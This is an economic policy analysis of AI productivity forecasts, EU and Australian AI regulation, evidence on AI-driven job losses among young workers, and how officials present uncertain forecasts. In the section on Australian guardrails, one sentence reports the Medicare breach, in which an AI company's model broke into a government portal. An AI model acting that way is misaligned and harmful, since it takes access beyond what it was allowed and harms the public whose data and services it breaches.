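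The Commission's headline figure for this reform was an estimate of savings in administrative costs, not of productivity. The Commission expected its whole package of digital simplification, which also covered data and cybersecurity rules, to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. That total, spread over several years, is about 0.03 per cent of one year's EU output. The gain from AI is much larger even in the slower of the ECB's two scenarios, in which AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the euro area, or roughly €30 billion in the first year alone.

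Late technical standards best explain the timing of the delay. These standards translate the act's general requirements into steps that a company can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists among the reasons for the delay a wish to have standards and guidelines ready before the obligations began. A firm cannot sensibly prove compliance with a standard that does not exist, so this argument holds whether AI adds 0.07 or 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Draghi's campaign probably made the Commission readier to accept a delay that it had ruled out in July, but a different productivity forecast would have changed little.

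### The gigafactories

The EU has also used the competitiveness argument to justify spending. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies and researchers could train large models. By November 2026 she was describing seven sites costing about €30 billion.

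As with Britain's AI plan, a forecast of AI's total effect is the wrong guide to whether the €30 billion centres are worth building, because European firms can rent AI from American companies. If the chips last five years, the centres will cost €6 billion a year before running costs, or about 0.03 per cent of EU output. They could plausibly add enough output to pay for themselves on low estimates as well as high ones, but only if companies use them for work they could not do as cheaply elsewhere.

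The better argument for the gigafactories is that they could make Europe less dependent on American firms. A government may reasonably pay for that, as it pays for energy reserves. It should then judge the plan by how much European computing capacity it secures, since having that capacity at home may raise measured productivity very little.

### From a large gain to lighter rules

The estimated gains support the case for lighter rules in both Australia and the EU, but they are too broad a measure of what the rules put at stake. The A$116 billion figure and the ECB's scenarios cover all uses of AI, including drafting emails and writing software, while the disputed rules covered mainly high-risk uses. If a tenth of Australia's gain came from high-risk uses and guardrails prevented a fifth of that portion, the loss would be about A$2.3 billion a year by the end of the decade, or between A$0.5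 billion and A$13 billion across the published range. Much more of the gain would be at stake if the law treated every general-purpose chatbot as high-risk, which is why the Productivity Commission's objection to the threshold was one of its strongest.

The Productivity Commission relied on studies of the GDPR to support the claim that rules reduce the productivity gain from AI. After the GDPR took effect, European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent relative to American firms, and venture investment in European technology fell by 24 per cent. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the market halved. These large effects make the worry hard to dismiss. But most of the studies cover only the first years, as the Productivity Commission acknowledges, and the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the guardrails would have applied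 to far fewer. The Productivity Commission also noted that many large organisations already followed similar practices, in which case making them mandatory would have cost those organisations little and added little safety.

Australia's own record casts some doubt on this claim. Its businesses appear to adopt AI more slowly than foreign businesses, even though the country has had no general AI law. The threat of one may have contributed, but the Productivity Commission itself is uncertain how much policy has to do with the lag and suggests that Australia's generally low business investment may explain some of it.

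The European Commission estimated the cost of the high-risk rules when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For an average system priced at €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, together 5 to 9 per cent of the price. It expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Costs like these could deter a small company, but they would not by themselves hold back Europe's productivity.

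A more serious risk than paperwork is that firms delay using AI because they are unsure what the law requires. The ECB's fast and slow scenarios differ by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, which after ten years is worth €150 billion to €300 billion a year to the euro area. If the high-risk rules moved Europe a tenth of the way from the fast path to the slow one, they would by then cost €15 billion to €30 billion a year, far more than lighter rules could save in paperwork. Supporters of lighter rules could have made this argument with the ECB's cautious figures instead of Goldman's. But they lacked evidence that the rules would have an effect that large, since the ECB's staff did not attribute any of the difference between the scenarios to regulation.

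The claim that the loss would exceed the harm has the least support. The Productivity Commission described possible harms, including wrong medical advice, discrimination and fraud, but put no value on them. It argued that few of these risks are wholly new and that regulators should count only the additional harm AI causes. That is the right measure, and it could be small for some uses and large for others. The Medicare breach shows how hard it is to estimate in advance. Break-ins to government portals were a familiar risk, but after an AI company's model carried one out, the government decided it needed new reporting duties and a new regulator for such cases.

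On the illustrative figures above, Australia's guardrails would have been worthwhile if they prevented more than about A$2.3 billion of harm a year. Nobody knows whether they would have prevented that much. Regulators already hold some of the relevant evidence in complaints about refused loans, reports of faulty medical devices and records of fraud. The reviews of existing law that the Productivity Commission recommended would have been a natural place to collect it.

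## Forecasts of job losses and what governments did about them

Forecasts of how many jobs AI will remove range from almost none to nearly a quarter of all employment. A government has to put a growth figure in its budget, but it can put off choosing a figure for jobs lost to AI. The United States and Britain have mostly put off that choice while collecting data and offering training.

### The range of forecasts

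The best-known estimate, published by IMF staff in January 2024, is that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, with about 60 per cent exposed in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, attribute the difference largely to rich countries having more office and other mental work.

The 40 per cent is the share of jobs exposed to AI, not a forecast of losses. In *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2024), expected roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit from AI. In the other half, AI might take over key tasks, which could lower wages and reduce hiring, and in extreme cases some jobs might disappear. By that estimate, about 30 per cent of jobs in advanced economies face weaker demand, and an unknown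 but smaller share might disappear.

Two months later the think tank IPPR published *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, which does estimate job losses. The 8 million, roughly a quarter of British jobs, is the upper limit of several scenarios, and others have large gains in wages and GDP instead. Much depends on how thoroughly firms adopt the technology. IPPR estimated that existing generative AI could affect 11 per cent of tasks, or 59 per cent if companies integrated it more deeply.

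Business leaders have made starker predictions, and *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) collects several of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had expected more job displacement by now. All four profit from AI or invest in it, yet they disagree, so commercial interest explains little of what they say.

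The highest academic figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2025), which models a labour market where workers and firms need time to find each other. The economy can settle in one of three states: no AI, some AI with higher unemployment, or ever more AI with lasting growth and little effect on employment. In the second state, productivity more than triples but employment ends up 23 per cent lower, with half of that loss in the first five years. Applied to about 160 million American jobs, that would mean some 18 million fewer after five years, or about 300,000 a month. Because the third state has hardly any job losses, a forecast of very fast growth need not include mass unemployment. Plausible changes to the model's inputs also alter which state it reaches, so the 23 per cent is more a worked example than a prediction.

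Many labour economists expect much less. In the New York Fed's *Minutes of the Spring 2026 Economic Advisory Panel Meeting* (2026), Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, judged that AI had created some jobs and had not significantly affected job destruction. Another panellist doubted that the disruption would ever be very large, because manufacturing took 50 years and several outside shocks to shrink from a third of employment to a tenth. Manufacturing's share fell by less than half a percentage point a year, about a fifth of the pace in the 23 per cent case. But firms can install software faster than they can move factories, so AI may displace workers faster than this precedent suggests.

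The same panellist argued that the most exposed sectors, such as technology, employ too few people for job losses there to reduce total employment much. This holds only if AI's effects stay within those sectors. The IMF's 60 per cent includes clerks, analysts and administrators in every industry, and if AI replaces them, total employment could fall substantially even though the technology sector is small.

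### Why exposure is not displacement

Several of the studies below use an exposure score that counts a task in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if that would require extra software (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*). An employer may still find an exposed task too expensive to automate, as Acemoglu assumed for most exposed tasks.

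Even when firms do use AI, the effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose ten accountants each prepare 100 tax returns a year, and AI cuts the time per return by a fifth. Eight of them can now prepare the same 1,000 returns, so the firm needs two fewer accountants unless lower fees bring in another 250 returns, enough to keep all ten. But if those clients come from a rival, the rival loses the jobs instead. Lower fees save jobs overall only if people who used to do their own taxes start to pay for help.

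Law and custom also affect a job's risk of displacement by AI. Economists at the IMF compare judges with clerical workers, both highly exposed to AI. Society expects a human to decide court cases, so AI is likely to help judges work faster. Clerical workers have little such protection and face a higher risk of displacement. The economists therefore also score how far a job's setting shields it, including how serious an error would be and how much of the work is routine. Adding this score gives a better guide to risk than exposure alone, although social norms can change once a technology has proved reliable.

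### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed group of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

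About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and most of the rest comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so the figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample.

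There are good reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the gap. It grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent a year later, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people use it as an aid. Higher interest rates or the spread of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

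But the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT. The education result is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also report that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices when they controlled for each firm's overall hiring. The 2025 versions of the study had led with estimates that included this control, first 13 and then 16 per cent. The newer, larger figure comes from a simpler comparison with fewer controls, and the researchers call it descriptive, not causal.

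Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in public data. They compared how the ratio of employment in exposed jobs to employment in other jobs changed for young and older workers. Relative to older workers, the ratio for young workers fell by about 16 per cent in government records of employment by industry, and by about 12 per cent in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey result is fragile, because it shrank to about 2 per cent when they weighted small and large groups of workers equally.

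They then applied the method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found relative losses of between 15 and 18 per cent. Firms that want to cut costs usually stop recruiting before they dismiss people, with or without AI. In the earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment held steady or grew. There has also been no recession since 2022, and Meng and Chen found the recent loss unusually large for a period without one. AI is a plausible cause of the weaker demand for beginners in these jobs, but Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates.

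Researchers also disagree about what happened to the young workers missing from AI-exposed jobs. Economists at the Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, such as from college, and that layoffs and long job searches explained little. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Cleveland Fed in November, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because unemployed people take longer to find a new job. Both find that firms are hiring less but not dismissing people faster.

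### Unemployment and layoffs

If AI had displaced large numbers of beginners, unemployment among new graduates should have jumped. Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in summer 2026, the first summer when they thought AI use at work might be wide enough for its effects to show. They used the Current Population Survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with graduates of the same age in those months of the previous four years, with older graduates, and with young people without degrees. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking generally raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either, so Fink's fear for that year's graduates had not come true by August.

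This does not contradict the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to be a junior analyst but works in a shop is not counted as unemployed, although a payroll study will show one fewer analyst. She loses pay and training, possibly for years. The survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, so it could easily miss a modest rise in unemployment among them.

AI appears to explain a limited part of the weakness in the overall job market. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a Richmond Fed paper, examines why Americans were leaving unemployment more slowly in March 2026 than in July 2023. The slowdown was sharpest among workers with a strong record of employment in exposed occupations. That group is a small part of the unemployed, so highly exposed workers account for at most about a third of the total slowdown, and less exposed workers account for roughly half. The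 paper's exposure scores date from 2020, before the current language models, so the division between the two groups is approximate.

Two studies that Fortune (2026) reported in May were also reassuring overall. Goldman Sachs economists found that the mismatch between workers and available jobs had fallen below its pre-pandemic level, and New York Fed economists found little link between overall exposure to AI and falling job postings. In July, Fed chair Kevin Warsh told a congressional committee that AI "hasn't displaced workers at this point", but he thought it was too early to know whether that would last, according to FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026).

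According to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. If AI had pushed out all of those million people, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6 per cent. Much of the shrinkage must have other causes, since the population is ageing and immigration has dropped. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, read the jobs report as a sign that firms could not find workers. Under either reading, a loss of 6,000 jobs is far smaller than 300,000 a month.

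Firms' own statements give a different impression. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, 21 per cent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. They had rarely cited AI in the three months before November. In November the companies naming it included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms, which is some evidence that its effects are spreading.

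The count of job cuts blamed on AI can be too high, because telling investors that AI made cuts possible sounds better than admitting to weak sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. The count can also be too low. Some firms may prefer not to mention AI and, more importantly, firms don't announce the junior posts they leave empty. Reduced hiring is the most plausible way AI affects young workers. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, and the cuts blamed on AI come to less than 1 per cent of that total.

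### What governments have in force

American federal policy consists mainly of measurement. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which classifies occupations by their exposure to AI. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) sets out which existing federal surveys are relevant to AI at work. Official sources either do not collect the right information or cannot give precise results for groups as small as young workers in exposed jobs, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from a private payroll company. The Fed's task force on productivity and jobs also studies AI's effects on work, but only to advise the Fed.

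In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work, and to use money it already had to retrain displaced workers quickly. That approach suits a government that expects few job losses, but the money would not go far if millions of people needed retraining at once.

California has gone further in monitoring. Its employment department works with researchers at the University of California, and *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports monthly figures on new claims for unemployment benefit, grouped by how exposed the claimant's old job was to AI. It found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers up to May 2026, but claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. In September the three-month average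 of claims from highly exposed occupations was falling, by 4 or 9 per cent depending on the measure of exposure.

The tracker is quick and cheap, and its data are public, so anyone can use it to check a politician's claim about AI layoffs. But new graduates who have never held a job generally cannot claim unemployment benefit, so the tracker misses the group that the payroll data suggest is worst affected.

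Three states now require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella. These rules replace voluntary announcements with formal ones, which should make the numbers more consistent. But they give firms a reason to call a layoff restructuring, and they do not cover jobs that firms never advertise.

Britain has combined research with training. When the MP Catherine Fookes asked in November 2026 how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, the minister Andrew Western named the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on productivity, employment and living standards. According to his answer in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the Budget gave the institute an extra £23 million. That is about 1% of the £2 billion the government has committed to computing capacity. The government also has a unit on AI and the future of work, but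 Western did not mention it, so the institute now seems to be the main body doing this research.

Every adult in Britain can take free AI training, and the government wants to give 10 million workers, nearly a third of the workforce, AI skills by 2030. A separate programme, TechFirst, provides AI training to more than 400,000 young people, and ministers are developing apprenticeships and AI work placements through an existing jobs guarantee. The placements fit the evidence best, because a first job helps a young person more than a course does if firms have stopped hiring beginners.

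Western's answer gave no estimate of how many jobs AI might remove, and the programmes do not seem to depend on one. But they do assume that people's jobs will survive and change, as the low forecast implies, because teaching people to use AI helps them if that happens. Freedman (2026) points out in *What's Plan B?* that Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment also assumes that plenty of jobs will be available. Milburn acknowledges that AI could have a big effect, but has no alternative plan if it does.

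### What legislators have proposed

Plans that would cost more or require more of firms remain proposals in the US Congress. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their workforces, including layoffs, to the Labor Department. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes two senators, one from each party, pressing for better federal data in July 2026. Experts told Roll Call that changes in the tasks people do might matter more than mass unemployment. That is a reason to ask firms about duties and hiring as well as layoffs.

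Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) would tax the AI industry and put the money into a fund for job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. Its backers include the Teamsters union and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. Jason Goldman, a former White House official who once built internet platforms, said he had watched policy arrive "years after the consequences did".

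Other proposals would help people who have already lost their jobs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several bills, including one from Senator Ron Wyden that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes insurance for displaced workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for helping people who lose a job for any reason. This is more practical because officials would not have to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff, a question economists have not settled even with millions of payroll records.

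The table sets each measure against the two forecasts.

| Measure | Status | If AI removes few jobs | If AI removes many jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statistics, California's tracker, Britain's institute | In force | Worth having, since they are cheap and can prevent needless spending | Essential for timing a response, but no help to workers |
| State rules on disclosing AI in layoffs | In force | Little benefit, at a small cost to firms | Some warning, though they miss unfilled posts |
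| Britain's AI training for 10 million workers | In force | Strong case, because most jobs change and remain | Helps people who keep their jobs, but few of those who lose them |
| Apprenticeships and placements for the young | Britain, in development | Good case, because hiring of beginners may already be weak | Good case, but on a much larger scale |
| Federal reporting by firms | Proposed | Modest case, mainly for research | Strong case, if it covers hiring |
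| Tax on the AI industry to fund training and a safety net | Proposed | Weak case for the tax, better for the spending | Strong case |
| Better unemployment benefits, whatever the cause | Proposed | Good case, and costs stay moderate | Strong case, but very expensive |

### Too little or too early

Critics think governments are doing far too little. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* accepts that nobody knows how fast or how large the dislocation will be, but argues that this is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. Freedman reports that Liz Kendall, until recently Britain's minister responsible for AI, thinks the country is unprepared for AI's effect on jobs, which she has called arguably a more pressing concern than the existential risks that dominate public debate.

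If the high forecast is right, the critics are correct about training. In the 23 per cent case, the United States would lose well over three million jobs a year for five years, leaving too few vacancies for retrained workers. Monitoring would reveal the problem within months, but a legislature would still have to design, pass and fund a programme while unemployment was rising.

Acting early also has drawbacks, which vary by measure. A tax on AI companies raises the price of the technology for every firm that uses it. If the low forecast is right, the tax sacrifices some productivity to address a problem that barely exists. Retraining can go to the wrong people. Borovičková and Macaluso warn that programmes for workers in exposed occupations would miss most of the decline in job-finding, which falls on people whose work has little to do with AI. A government that had planned in early 2026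 for Fink's wave of unemployed graduates would have prepared for something the summer's data do not show.

That reply is a strong argument against large programmes designed only for people harmed by AI, but a much weaker one against better unemployment benefits or more entry-level placements, which would also help people in an ordinary downturn. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, and these measures would count mostly as buffers and shifts. Brakes, which slow the use of AI, need much firmer evidence of harm because they prevent gains as well as losses.

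Neither camp pays enough attention to how the damage seems to occur. Most of the measures and bills respond to layoffs, while the evidence so far is of firms not hiring. Longer unemployment benefits do not help a graduate who has never qualified for them, and a layoff disclosure rule does not cover a vacancy that a firm dropped. Paying employers to take on beginners, or asking firms how many junior posts they have left unfilled, would address the problem researchers already see. Both would be reasonable even if interest rates, not AI, turned out to be the cause.

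A higher official forecast of job losses would probably have changed policy more in Britain than in the United States, where the larger proposals await votes in a Congress divided over much more than the forecasts. British ministers control their own programmes, and they have spent mainly on skills for jobs that they expect to continue. That expectation is now less secure. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee, in remarks Freedman quotes, that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Officials are reportedly hurrying to add AI policies to a ten-year plan, which has to assume some level of employment in its final year.

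## How the uncertainty was presented to the public

The minister Andrew Western told Parliament how Britain was monitoring AI's effect on graduate jobs but did not estimate how many jobs might be lost. Other officials published a single figure, a maximum, a range, a set of scenarios or a probability. Few members of the public will read the calculations behind such statements, so what they learn depends heavily on which form officials choose.

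### Six ways to state an uncertain estimate

| Form | Example | What the audience could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number in a baseline forecast | CBO: AI adds 0.1 points a year | How much of the forecast growth depended on AI | How likely a much higher or lower figure was |
| "Up to" figure | British government: up to £47 billion a year | The gain if everything went well | The gain that ministers expected |
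| Range | British government, citing the OECD: 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | That the high estimate was three times the low one | That the budget forecast used a figure below the range |
| Named scenarios | Warsh: a shared boom, a boom with job losses, a bust | Which outcomes the Fed's staff were studying | How likely each was, and what the Fed would do |
| Stated probability | Musalem: 25 per cent chance that the US was in a period of high productivity growth | How weak the evidence of a boom was in early 2026 | Whether AI would cause one later |
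| No forecast | Western: no estimate of job losses | Which programmes the government was running | How many job losses those programmes could cope with |

None of these statements was false, but each left out something voters or investors needed. The British public learned much more from the OECD's range than from the maximum it replaced, but a reader could reasonably have assumed that the budget's figure fell within that range.

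A range can also mislead when the outcomes in its middle are unlikely. Suppose AI has an even chance of adding either 0.1 or 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. The average is 0.8, which nobody expects, and a range from 0.1 to 1.5 would wrongly suggest that the middle was the most likely result. Economists at the BIS make this point in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), using the example of inflation in 2021 and 2022, which might have faded quickly or set off a spiral of wage and price rises. A forecast that averaged the two was a poor guide to either, and they think scenarios work better in such cases.

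### Manski's criticism of exact figures

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "incredible certitude", with "incredible" meaning "not believable", for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) divides the practice into six types, at least two of which fit the forecasts of AI. A "conventional certitude" is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. The CBO's cost estimates come close to this, because both parties in Congress usually start their arguments from them. "Duelling certitudes" are contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points and Goldman's of 1.5 become an example whenever someone quotes one of them without its assumptions.

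Curry (2018), in *The lure of incredible certitude*, quotes Manski on the harm of overstating certainty. Policymakers who believe a prediction is accurate see little value in research that might improve it. They also have no reason to diversify their policies or wait for more information.

Manski prefers to publish bounds, which let readers see how much of a result comes from the assumptions. In Acemoglu's formula, if a forecaster assumes only that each input lies between Acemoglu's value and the highest one that Aghion and Bunel use, with labour's share of costs fixed at 57 per cent, AI raises TFP by between 0.7 and 11 per cent over ten years. If the forecaster also assumes that 40 per cent of the economy is exposed and that half of the exposed tasks are worth automating, the range narrows to between 3.1 and 4.6 per cent. The forecaster has added two assumptions and no data, so a reader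 who doubts either assumption can go back to the wider range.

The argument for exact figures is that some decisions cannot use a range. In November 2025 the OBR's productivity scenarios for the British budget ranged from a £6 billion deficit to a £59 billion surplus, but the law still required the OBR to judge whether Rachel Reeves had met her fiscal rule. The US Congress similarly needs a single official cost estimate for a bill before it can apply its budget rules. Manski (2019), in *The lure of incredible certitude*, weighed the reasons people give for reporting exact figures and accepted them at most in limited settings.

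A legal budget test probably does need a single number, but the forecaster can still publish others beside it. The OBR published its scenarios, the probability of meeting the rule, and a figure of up to 0.8 points for AI alongside the 0.2 it used. The CBO published ranges for growth as a whole but none for its AI assumption, so Manski's criticism applies more strongly to the CBO. Central banks have less need for a single figure. The Bank of England says it does not mechanically link its interest-rate decisions to any one form of analysis.

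### How people react to ranges and hedges

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on this question, with 4,249 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". In a similar test that followed on the BBC News website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw that wording followed by a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent.

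Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with Covid statistics in 12 countries in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Their second study, in Britain, included forecasts. Some participants read that the country should expect about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The table shows the change in trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, compared with people who saw the number alone.

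| Experiment | Participants | With a range | With a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first online experiment | 1,122 | –0.21 (not significant) | –1.01 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | 1,531 | no significant change | no significant change (the word "estimated" only) |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | –0.15 | –0.26 |
| Kerr and colleagues, current and forecast deaths | 2,309 | +0.11 (not significant) | –0.36 |

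Giving a range lowered trust less than hedging in words did. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small effect, while a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.55, a medium-sized one. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with a hedge (0.21). The pattern held for immigration, a subject on which the British disagree strongly, and people's opinions about immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

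Part of the reason may be that readers take little notice of ranges. In the second Covid study, people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 deaths rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the figure of 591. In most of the other experiments, a range made the number seem less certain, but doubling the width of the range made no clear difference.

Kerr and colleagues, however, cite a study in which giving a range for future Covid deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. Averages also hide disagreement among participants. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8 and 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

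These experiments also used much narrower ranges than an AI forecaster would need. The highest Covid figure was about three times the lowest, whereas the highest conventional estimate of AI's contribution to growth is almost fifty times the lowest. The AI estimates vary because economists disagree about how the world works, not because of sampling error. Readers might well forgive a margin of error more easily than an official's admission that experts disagree.

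*Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), examined how people respond when a central bank's forecast turns out to be wrong. It collected about 1,600 sets of answers from a sample representative of the British public. Participants studied twelve years of inflation in an imaginary economy and predicted the next three. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, which surrounds the line with shaded bands showing the range of likely outcomes. After learning that the first year's forecast had missed, they revised their predictions.

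At first, people who saw the forecast as a single line made predictions slightly closer to the central bank's than those who saw a fan chart, by 0.03 percentage points. Before seeing any forecast, 65 per cent of participants predicted inflation within half a point of the bank's figure for the final year. That share rose to 90 per cent after they saw the forecast and fell back to 65 per cent after inflation missed it. The predictions of people who had seen a fan chart drifted less. After the most damaging errors, when inflation jumped well above the forecast and away from where the bank expected it to settle, their predictions were about 0.25 points closer to the bank's than those of people who had seen a single line. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the bank issued a new forecast, so the benefit may not last long.

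The laboratory study *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* found instead that showing a range of outcomes makes a central bank's projections less credible. Both results can hold if a single-line forecast is more persuasive until it proves wrong. Most published AI forecasts must turn out wrong, so the experiment that included a wrong forecast is the better guide for AI.

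McMahon and colleagues also showed various kinds of forecast to 300 members of the public. Half of those who saw a single line thought it showed little uncertainty, although it gave no information about uncertainty. Many readers of the CBO's 0.1-point figure may make the same mistake.

### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

Former Fed chair Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after several years of unusually large errors. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that other central banks had done about as badly. But the Bank gave its central forecast an unusually large role in explaining decisions, and the forecast sometimes rested on assumptions that the rate-setters did not believe. In August 2022 the forecast showed high inflation and a long recession, partly because the Bank's conventions required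 it to assume that the government would do nothing about energy bills, which hardly anyone expected.

Bernanke recommended that the Bank give the central forecast less prominence and publish selected scenarios alongside it. A scenario can show how the committee would probably set interest rates if the economy took a different course, which helps people anticipate decisions without the committee promising anything. He also advised the Bank to replace its fan charts with a regular account of past forecast errors and current risks. Committee members adjusted the width and tilt of the charts' bands based on little data, which gave a false impression of precision, and the press rarely printed the charts.

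The case against fan charts now looks weaker because McMahon and colleagues found that the public understood them better than most alternatives. But they paid participants to study a chart, while Bernanke complained that few people look at the charts at all. They did not test scenarios, so their results don't show whether the Bank's new method works better than the old one.

When the Bank published Bernanke's review, it promised to act on all 12 recommendations. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor, explained in *What if things are different?* (2025) how scenarios help rate-setters think about an economy that departs from the baseline. In April 2026, with the war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank went further than Bernanke had advised. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank had replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, ranging from a short energy shock with weak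 spending to a much more inflationary one. Alan Taylor, a member of its rate-setting committee, pointed out in *Central reservations* (2026) that the report contained nothing that could be called a central forecast. A month earlier, the ECB had replaced its fan charts with three scenarios, according to Modeling Unforeseeable Future's *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026).

The BIS economists found that about 45 per cent of 25 central banks published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25 per cent before the pandemic. Almost three-quarters still used fan charts.

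### Warsh's preference for saying less

Warsh also wants central banks to stop making promises they may have to break, but his remedy is to give fewer hints about future decisions. Many central banks have come to agree. In the 2010s more than 55 per cent of central banks in the BIS sample described the likely direction of interest rates in their statements, but by 2025 only 20 per cent did. The public tended to hear even conditional hints as commitments, which became a problem when inflation surged after the pandemic and rates had to rise quickly.

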